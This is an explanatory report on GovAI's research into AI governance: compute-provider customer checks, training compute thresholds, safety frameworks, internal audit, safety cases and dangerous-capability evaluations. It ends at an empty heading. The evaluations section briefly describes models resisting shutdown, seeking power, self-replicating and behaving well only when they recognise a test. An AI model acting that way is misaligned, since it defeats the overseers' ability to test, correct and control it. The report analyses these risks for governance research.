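Most AI developers rent compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checks like those that banks carry out to prevent money laundering. They would work as follows:

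1. The government sets a threshold, at first roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into FLOP.
2. When a customer nears the threshold, the provider asks for its registration papers, its directors and its real owners, including anyone with at least a 25 per cent stake. The provider checks the answers against official registers and asks what the compute is for.
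3. The provider watches for broad changes, such as a customer switching from running a model to training one, without reading the customer's code or data.
4. It compares the customer with a government profile of high risk. Warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models need. The provider reports any match to the government.
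5. It keeps records, and refuses service where the law requires this.

The history of banking suggests two problems. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also learned to split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or providers. To catch this, rival cloud companies would have to share customer information, which American competition law may restrict.

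Egan and Heim expected the costs to be low because only a handful of customers would cross the threshold. They were less confident about checking what customers said they were doing. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to keep them from seeing the customer's data. They can still see the number and type of chips, how they are connected and how long they run, which helps distinguish training from other work.

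The scheme was also meant to close a gap in American export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, fearing that American providers would lose business while China built up its own supply. They preferred to deny large amounts of compute only to organisations on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist.

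They also argued that the cloud gives a government finer control than chip sales do, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while exported chips cannot be recalled. This advantage is limited, because a customer who has finished training a model can download the weights and keep them after the account is closed.

GovAI continued to work on export controls. Its publications from 2023 and early 2024 include an article on Chinese firms evading the controls, advice to American officials on cloud access, and a study of hardware features that could justify exempting some chips. Its later work for American policymakers also covered export promotion.

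### Who would report what

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of large computing jobs, verify customers' claims, and cut off those who break the rules. According to Heim and colleagues, providers probably already have the data they need to tell training from ordinary use and to measure the compute used. But providers cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

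Their case study was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Under the order, developers would tell the government about any plans to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, how they protected its weights, and the results of their safety tests. Cloud providers would identify foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model. They would not have to report American customers, so the government would rely on what American developers reported about themselves.

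Heim and colleagues wanted providers to report large domestic customers too, so that officials could compare the two accounts. If Congress later required licences, providers could refuse to serve a developer without one. Many providers, however, are not independent of their customers. Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have ties to Anthropic. Google also trains its own models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues say the duties should cover in-house computing as well, but a company reporting on itself would not give officials a second account to compare. They also accept that developers could move abroad unless other countries adopt similar rules.

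The US Commerce Department proposed rules for cloud providers in January 2024 and reporting rules for developers that September. It had not finalised either set when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The idea of checking foreign cloud customers did not depend on Biden's order, because Trump had signed one on the subject in January 2021.

The US government did not get the idea of customer checks from Egan and Heim, though they worked it out in more detail. When GovAI wrote in its report for 2023 that the government was exploring such checks, it linked to the 2021 order, which came more than two years before Egan and Heim's paper. Microsoft had also called for the checks before them, as they acknowledge.

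### Training compute as a first filter

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer comes under a legal duty. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is there because the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

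6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it afterwards. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 16,000 chips would take about 12 weeks to train the example model, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. At their estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the chip time would cost about $25 million.

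The formula gives the same result whatever the model learns, whether the 15 trillion tokens are about virology or cookery. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to mean more risk. All three links are imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

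They therefore want governments to use thresholds only as a first filter. A developer that exceeds one would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards are needed. The developer might take precautions during training, such as tighter security, but could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless. EU law on online platforms similarly imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users. Tests of capability and estimates of risk are closer to what regulators care about, but they are hard to obtain before a model exists.

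Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", had objected that compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds soon go out of date. Heim and Koessler accept much of this but argue that she misjudges what thresholds are for. A crude filter does little damage if it wrongly catches a harmless model, since the developer only has to run some extra tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because then nobody has to test it. Some biological models could fall below the threshold, since they generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones. Heim and Koessler leave such models mainly to other laws.

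### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report to the government | Ended in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Providers notify the European Commission, test models and reduce serious risks | Duties began in August 2025 |
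| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 | Export controls on some models | Officials announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with extra duties for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

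The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk. A provider can try to show that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has a comparable impact. This approach is close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

Unlike the EU, they would count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data, and California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The legislators' choice looks better now, because developers have since put much more compute into these later stages.

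The strongest evidence that GovAI influenced these numbers is the 10^26 FLOP example in the 2023 white paper, which came out three months before Biden's order. But 10^26 was a round number just above the training compute of the largest models at the time, and others could easily have chosen it independently.

The 2024 papers came too late to shape the US executive order or the main terms of the AI Act, which EU negotiators agreed in December 2023. Heim and Koessler were endorsing decisions governments had already made when they found that both mostly use thresholds in the right way. GovAI's report for 2023 says that Heim's work "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK", but does not name a decision he changed.

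GovAI may have had more effect on how the EU applies its AI Act. GovAI says some of its staff began giving expert opinions on the Act's scope in 2024 through the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and that this continued in 2025. That gave them access to people interpreting the law, but GovAI does not say what they advised or whether the Commission agreed.

### Efficiency and compute at run time

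The effect of a fixed threshold changes each year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.1 × 10^25, and so fall below the American threshold. This is a reason to lower the threshold. But AI chip performance per dollar was doubling about every 2.1 years, so a lower threshold would also cover more small companies. Heim and Koessler think regulators may have to raise or lower the threshold, depending on how dangerous the models turn out to be and how well society can cope with them.

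A different problem appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1. It gives better answers if it spends more compute on each question, after training has finished. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this could break the whole approach of regulating models by their training compute. Ord, who was then a director of GovAI, offers a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

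effective orders of magnitude = training orders + 0.7 × run-time orders

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is well below every general threshold in the table. If a user increases its run-time compute by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 2.8 = 26.8, so the model would perform almost like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need only about 4.3 times its normal run-time compute to perform like a model at the 10^26 threshold.

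Ord also explains why the effect is limited. Extra run-time compute helps most with problems that reward long, methodical reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods eventually stop improving however much compute they get. But those limits were already rising, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The user also has to pay for the compute again with every task, which makes very heavy use expensive, although a criminal might need that much compute for only one task.

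Run-time compute is hard to include in a threshold because it depends on how people use a model, which the developer may not know in advance. Ord suggests that the rules could keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy run-time compute. He admits that this would make the rules more complicated and less clear.

In a paper published four months before o1, Heim and Koessler expected the link between training compute and risk to weaken gradually, and doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model skip several generations. Judging by Ord's figures, they were too confident, at least about the tasks where extra reasoning helps most.

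Their narrower claim has held up better. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds are still useful for initial screening but need to be paired with separate rules for compute at run time. Cloud providers could help enforce such rules, since running a popular model also takes thousands of chips. Monitoring this use would be harder than monitoring training, though, because a company can spread the work over many data centres, as Ord points out.

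### How many models will cross the line

A filter is useful to a regulator only if it catches a manageable number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would be caught at several thresholds, and GovAI says the work was meant to inform this kind of regulation. The table gives the paper's median forecast of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

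| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast the total compute used for AI would grow. They averaged two estimates, 3.4 times a year from one source and 6.3 from historical data, giving the lower figure three times the weight, and arrived at about 4.1. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, let the largest model take between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's total, and ran the calculation 1,000 times.

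Their ranges included every actual count they checked from 2020 to 2023. This is encouraging but not an independent test, because they built the method with data from the same years. Their database also covers only notable models, so the median forecasts are probably a little low.

The April 2025 figures allow a rough check on the forecast for 2026. About 30 public models were then above 10^25 FLOP, including six released in the previous two months. At a steady three a month, the total would reach about 91 by the end of 2026, which is within the forecast range and above the median. The upper threshold is harder to check because only two models had crossed it by April 2025. At least ten more would have to do so by the end of 2026 to reach the bottom of the range. These calculations only extend an earlier pace and do not replace a count of the models released in 2026. That count will rely heavily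 on estimates because leading developers often do not publish their training compute.

The number of models the EU regulates could be quite different from the forecast. Some models are available only in China, and the law may not cover models that only make images or video. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify a model, and the law could apply to them too.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. They expected that a threshold covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far would apply to about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around this steady number. But the 400-billion-parameter model would no longer be covered once someone trained a model with more than 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, even though it would be just as dangerous.

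## What frontier developers should do inside the company

Compute thresholds help regulators find the companies that build frontier models. GovAI has also studied how those companies should manage risk themselves. Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar who has published as Jonas Freund since 2025, has led much of this work and now heads GovAI's risk management team. He began in December 2022, nine months before any AI company published a safety framework, by borrowing ideas from banking.

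### Fifty practices and 51 experts

In spring 2023 GovAI asked 92 experts what "AGI labs" should do to reduce risk, and 51 replied. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The labs were the companies trying to build it, plus Microsoft and Meta. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The survey had 50 statements, with answers scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

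On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than 5 per cent disagreed. Seven practices had the support of 98 per cent, or 50 of the 51:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it
- test it for dangerous capabilities
- commission outside audits of it
- hire outside "red teams" to look for ways to misuse or break it
- restrict who can use it and how
- monitor how people use it
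- review research for possible harm before publishing it

Respondents were least keen on telling rival labs before releasing a powerful model, though the average score was still positive at 0.4. Holding back models much more capable than any existing one scored 0.6, and letting rivals' researchers examine a model before release scored 0.7.

A good part of this consensus comes from the choice of experts, few of whom would dismiss the risks. GovAI invited people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and Schuett and colleagues admit that they probably favoured those they knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs. Of the 33 who let GovAI publish their names, 11, including Dafoe, were at Google DeepMind, and one was Robert Trager of GovAI.

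Non-response matters less here than in GovAI's surveys of AI researchers. If all 41 people who did not reply had opposed one of the top seven practices, 50 of the 92 people invited (54 per cent) would still have supported it. But nobody knows how people GovAI did not invite would have answered, such as aviation safety engineers or researchers who think AGI is a distraction.

The abstract wording of the statements may also have raised the scores, as Schuett and colleagues suspect. Few people would object to "appropriate" restrictions, or to a pause when a model is "sufficiently" dangerous. Overall, lab employees agreed with the list more than academics did (1.54 against 1.16). Yet they gave lower scores to pausing development (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else) and to notifying a government before release (0.5, against 1.5 for academics). The sample was too small to rule out chance for either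 gap, but both practices would limit a lab's freedom to release its models.

### Who checks management

The survey also covered some ordinary corporate machinery, such as a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Respondents supported both, but less strongly, and Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the labs had either. In banking they are standard parts of a system that Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapted for AI companies:

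- The first line is the researchers and product managers, who handle the risks of what they build.
- The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports directly to the board of directors.

The system spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and 75 per cent of internal auditors in a 2015 survey said their organisation used it. Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a German survey of 37 heads of audit, managers of audited units reported a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. Critics say three lines can create false security, because people in each line assume another will catch the problem, and that second-line staff can come to share the attitudes of the people they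 are supposed to challenge.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for the third line, internal audit. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer gives them an estimate of the risks, and a head of audit tells them how reliable it is. Auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers and check whether staff follow the company's safety framework. Schuett accepts that audit slows work down and that auditors can lose their independence from executives.

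Schuett illustrates the need for the third line with OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of the directors then had to resign after an outcry inside and outside the company. Board members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. The first two lines answer to management, so they could not be expected to resolve such a dispute. The third line could have checked what executives told the board and reported back to the directors. Schuett says it is hard to tell whether this would have changed anything, since many details are not public. Better information might have settled the facts but would not have protected the directors from the outcry.

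Some companies use an ethics board as a further check. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices involved, including who should sit on the board and whether its decisions should bind the company. Google closed one such board a week after announcing it because of objections to some of its members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of the board's eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Members of an advisory board can do little else in that situation. The power to veto a release would give them more influence, but companies are least likely to grant that power.

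### Arguing that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from engineering, and according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers the risk of cyberattacks. Three of its authors worked at GovAI and four at the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

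The top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, because it cannot give attackers meaningful help. Researchers call this an inability argument. The developer supports it in four steps:

1. It separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for those the developer has to show that it will watch for them and can take the model offline quickly.
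2. It describes specific dangers. In the template's example, a technical person with no security training uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The sub-claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the next level of skill, that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
3. It chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack. These are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden string of characters. The pass mark comes from how well people at each level do without the model.
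4. It runs the tests and shows that the testers got the best out of the model, using good prompts, extra tools and further training.

The template starts with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help a beginner is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This reasoning is doubtful when the danger comes from the number of attacks, because a model that teaches a beginner nothing might still let an expert attack a hundred targets at once. Goemans and colleagues leave this problem for later research.

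They also list "defeaters", or ways each claim could be false. For example, a developer eager to release a model has a reason to test it on tasks it does badly. A hostile government may have secret data that it could use to train the model to perform better than it did for the testers. Taking a popular model offline is expensive, so the developer may hesitate in an emergency.

The template treats each claim as simply true or false, but the paper suggests adding probabilities. If a safety case depends on six independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 74 per cent.

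The inability argument fails once a model can do the tasks. The developer then has to show that safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model will reliably behave well even though it could do harm, and both are harder to establish. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent models have crossed developers' own thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It adds that filters and refusals still let some harmful requests through and offer no protection if the weights are stolen. GovAI's earlier general paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), warned that an inability argument might not be sufficient even for near-term systems.

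### Frameworks after the Seoul summit

Safety frameworks have spread much further than safety cases. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks, and four more joined later. In November 2024, GovAI and the UK institute held a conference on putting the commitments into practice. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The policies differ on important points. For instance, some provide for deleting a dangerous model's weights and others only for pausing development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

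GovAI researchers offered a way to compare companies' safety frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The rubric grades each framework from A to F on seven criteria, broken down into 21 indicators. The criteria cover whether the measures would work, whether the company is likely to follow them, and whether outsiders can check. The researchers wanted governments, academics and civil society to do the grading, rather than the companies themselves.

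Other organisations have since graded the frameworks by their own methods and given them low scores. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 of them against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 35 per cent, while the median was 18 per cent and the lowest score was 8 per cent.

Companies also choose their own thresholds. In work connected with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, GovAI researchers surveyed experts on who should set them. GovAI reports general agreement that several parties should do so together, which is far from current practice. The finding leaves open which parties should take part and who should decide if they disagree.

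A company can also publish a good framework and then ignore it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), another GovAI paper, proposes that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews. The reviews do not assess whether a framework is good enough, so a company with a weak one could pass easily.

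A reviewer with access to Google's records could settle a dispute over which model ran an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini models. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, Google said that the updated Deep Think ran on an older model and that the older model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newsletter concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on that model from the start.

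### When a rival is less careful

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of 13 published frameworks refer to competitors' models, openly or by implication. Amazon's is less clear than some of the others because it measures only the help a model gives beyond "publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include rival models.

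OpenAI has one of the most explicit clauses, which says the company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar clause, under which it would also press the US government to regulate. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another that is just as capable.

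To apply such a clause, a company has to judge correctly that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add much to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of these reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet worked out whether even its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Companies also keep some of their safeguards secret. The total risk can rise because some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, and because two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together.

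Small increases in risk can also add up. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5 per cent, each thinking its own increase too small to matter, the total would be 34 per cent higher. Williams and colleagues point out that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

The objection is strongest for accidents and weaker for deliberate misuse, since a terrorist needs only one unprotected model. But even for misuse, the company has to be sure that the unprotected model is as capable as its own.

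### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stronger ones, including security good enough to stop theft by a foreign state, into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised instead to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

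Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run GovAI's largest funder, led the revision.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund were critical at first and then became more positive. They worried less than others about the loss of the promise, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the competitor clause had always made the promise conditional. They also thought it better for the company to be honest than to retain a promise it would not follow. They welcomed the Risk Reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, but noted that Anthropic still mostly judges itself. The blogger thezvi was harsher, writing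 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions.

Williams and Freund present three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. This makes the third option look better than it should, because the list leaves out firmer commitments they describe elsewhere in the article. For example, Anthropic could have required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level, or guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

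Anthropic's old policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did not match them. The new policy starts with weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do so or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted that rule and none had a clear lead, none would have to strengthen its safeguards first. Anthropic also promises to try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar, but that still depends on a rival acting first.

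Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic's revision cannot explain all of this, since OpenAI had already added its competitor clause in April 2025. The institute graded nine companies' safety frameworks, and the highest grade was a B−. Anthropic has kept revising its framework, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

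### What companies adopted and what became law

| Recommendation | What companies did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests and red teaming | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already doing or developing both in 2023 | Company publications |
| Safety frameworks | Twelve companies had published one by December 2025 | The frameworks themselves |
| Outside compliance reviews | Anthropic and G42 promised them | Company commitments |
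| Internal audit of AI risks | Little sign of it by December 2025 | Gomez and colleagues' review of public information |
| Safety cases | Anthropic and Google DeepMind showed interest in 2024; in 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to write a similar argument for models that automate research | Company policies |
| Pausing when a model is too dangerous | Four leading companies weakened or dropped their pledges | Future of Life Institute |

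Companies have mostly adopted the practices that let them keep control of decisions. It is hard to credit GovAI with much of this, because Schuett and colleagues took many of their 50 statements from what the labs were already doing or planning. A match between the list and a company's policy is therefore weak evidence of influence. GovAI says that companies writing safety policies increasingly ask its researchers for advice, but it does not say which advice the companies took.

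Some critics think that voluntary measures delay regulation by letting governments believe that companies are already dealing with the problem. The promises have been unreliable. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. The Future of Life Institute complains in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that, without a legal minimum, a few companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect the basics.

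The reply is that law often follows practice. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues described a sequence in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators make them binding. Williams and Freund say that the frameworks served as a foundation for the state laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. Those laws came within a few years of the first framework, so voluntary practice did not prevent regulation, though it may have delayed it.

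The laws also let developers keep writing their own frameworks, which was a weakness of the voluntary system. The EU's Code of Practice goes further on internal checks. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, which is close to what Schuett wanted from internal audit. Anthropic now uses a separate framework to comply with the law, so it can loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing that framework.

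## Testing models and estimating the danger

Safety frameworks and safety cases both rely on tests of how dangerous a model is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) sets out what these tests should measure and which decisions they should affect. Toby Shevlane led the work at Google DeepMind. His 20 co-authors included Dafoe, who was also at Google DeepMind by then; Garfinkel and Anderljung of GovAI; and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

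### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues are concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They list nine dangerous capabilities to test a model for, including hacking, deception, manipulation, helping people acquire weapons, and escaping onto other computers and running copies of itself there. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully when nobody has asked it to, for example by resisting shutdown or seeking power.

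"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

That evidence is hard to get. A model may state that it does not mind being shut down, but this is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown. A model that behaves well in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, so Shevlane and colleagues want researchers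 to study models' internal workings too.

Developers would check smaller models for early warning signs before the main training run, then test the large model at regular intervals as it trains. If the results were worrying enough, they would pause the run, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release they would write a risk assessment, and regulators could guarantee outside researchers and auditors a minimum period of access to the model. Testing would continue after release, because users find new ways to get more out of a model. Shevlane and colleagues also suggested testing models before a company's own staff use them as coding assistants. The risk from this internal use has since attracted much more attention.

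Developers would report worrying results to other developers, auditors or regulators. This could backfire, since a company that learns it is behind may cut corners to catch up. One compromise in the paper is to report alignment problems promptly but dangerous capabilities only above a high threshold. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, so auditors may need to keep some tests secret.

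The paper does not specify how bad a result must be before a developer should stop. Deciding that requires an estimate of how much harm is likely to follow, as well as a test score.

### From a test score to a risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, who set up GovAI's threat-modelling team, tries to estimate the chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a complex virus in a laboratory from 1 to 11 per cent and helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. He equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

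He divides people into biology PhDs with laboratory training, science graduates, and everyone else. His model amounts to this formula:

chance of an epidemic = E × the sum, over the three groups, of (A × L × O × R)

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, O is the share of those who would also succeed outside one, and R is the share of those who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, which he puts at 20 per cent.

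The table applies the formula to his central estimates and adds his changes one at a time. The results differ slightly from his, which come from simulations.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 per cent |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1 to 11 per cent | 0.47 per cent |
| PhDs' success also rises from 20 to 40 per cent, and everyone else's from 0.1 to 1 per cent | 0.69 per cent |
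| The share who try also doubles, except among PhDs | 1.13 per cent |

Only about a third of the increase comes from the 10-point rise among science graduates, which a laboratory trial could measure. Nearly half comes from the plausible but hard-to-check assumption that more people would try if AI made success more likely. Righetti notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made terrorist groups more interested in biological weapons. He counts no separate increase from help with planning, because he assumes it only makes up for the newcomers' lower ability.

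The headline figures also imply a number of deaths per epidemic. The chance rises by 0.85 percentage points, so:

12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

Righetti's own central estimate is 2.5 million, which would give about 21,000 extra deaths a year. This probably differs from his headline figures because those are medians from the simulations, while 2.5 million is closer to an average, which a few very deadly epidemics pull upwards. A government weighing costs against benefits needs the average. If the uncertainty roughly follows a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of very high values, his published ranges imply an average increase of about 50,000 deaths a year. Much of that comes from rare, extreme cases, which are the hardest to estimate.

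Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting, reviewed the model. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. But their range for deaths in the AI scenario was 550 to 250,000, and for some inputs individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap. They had also read Righetti's draft before giving their numbers, so their similar medians only weakly support his.

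A randomised trial has since tested the kind of help the model assumes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that language models did not substantially increase the share of novices who completed complex laboratory procedures. However, novices with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps. The result suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of Righetti's threshold, but developers have since released much stronger ones.

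### What experts expected

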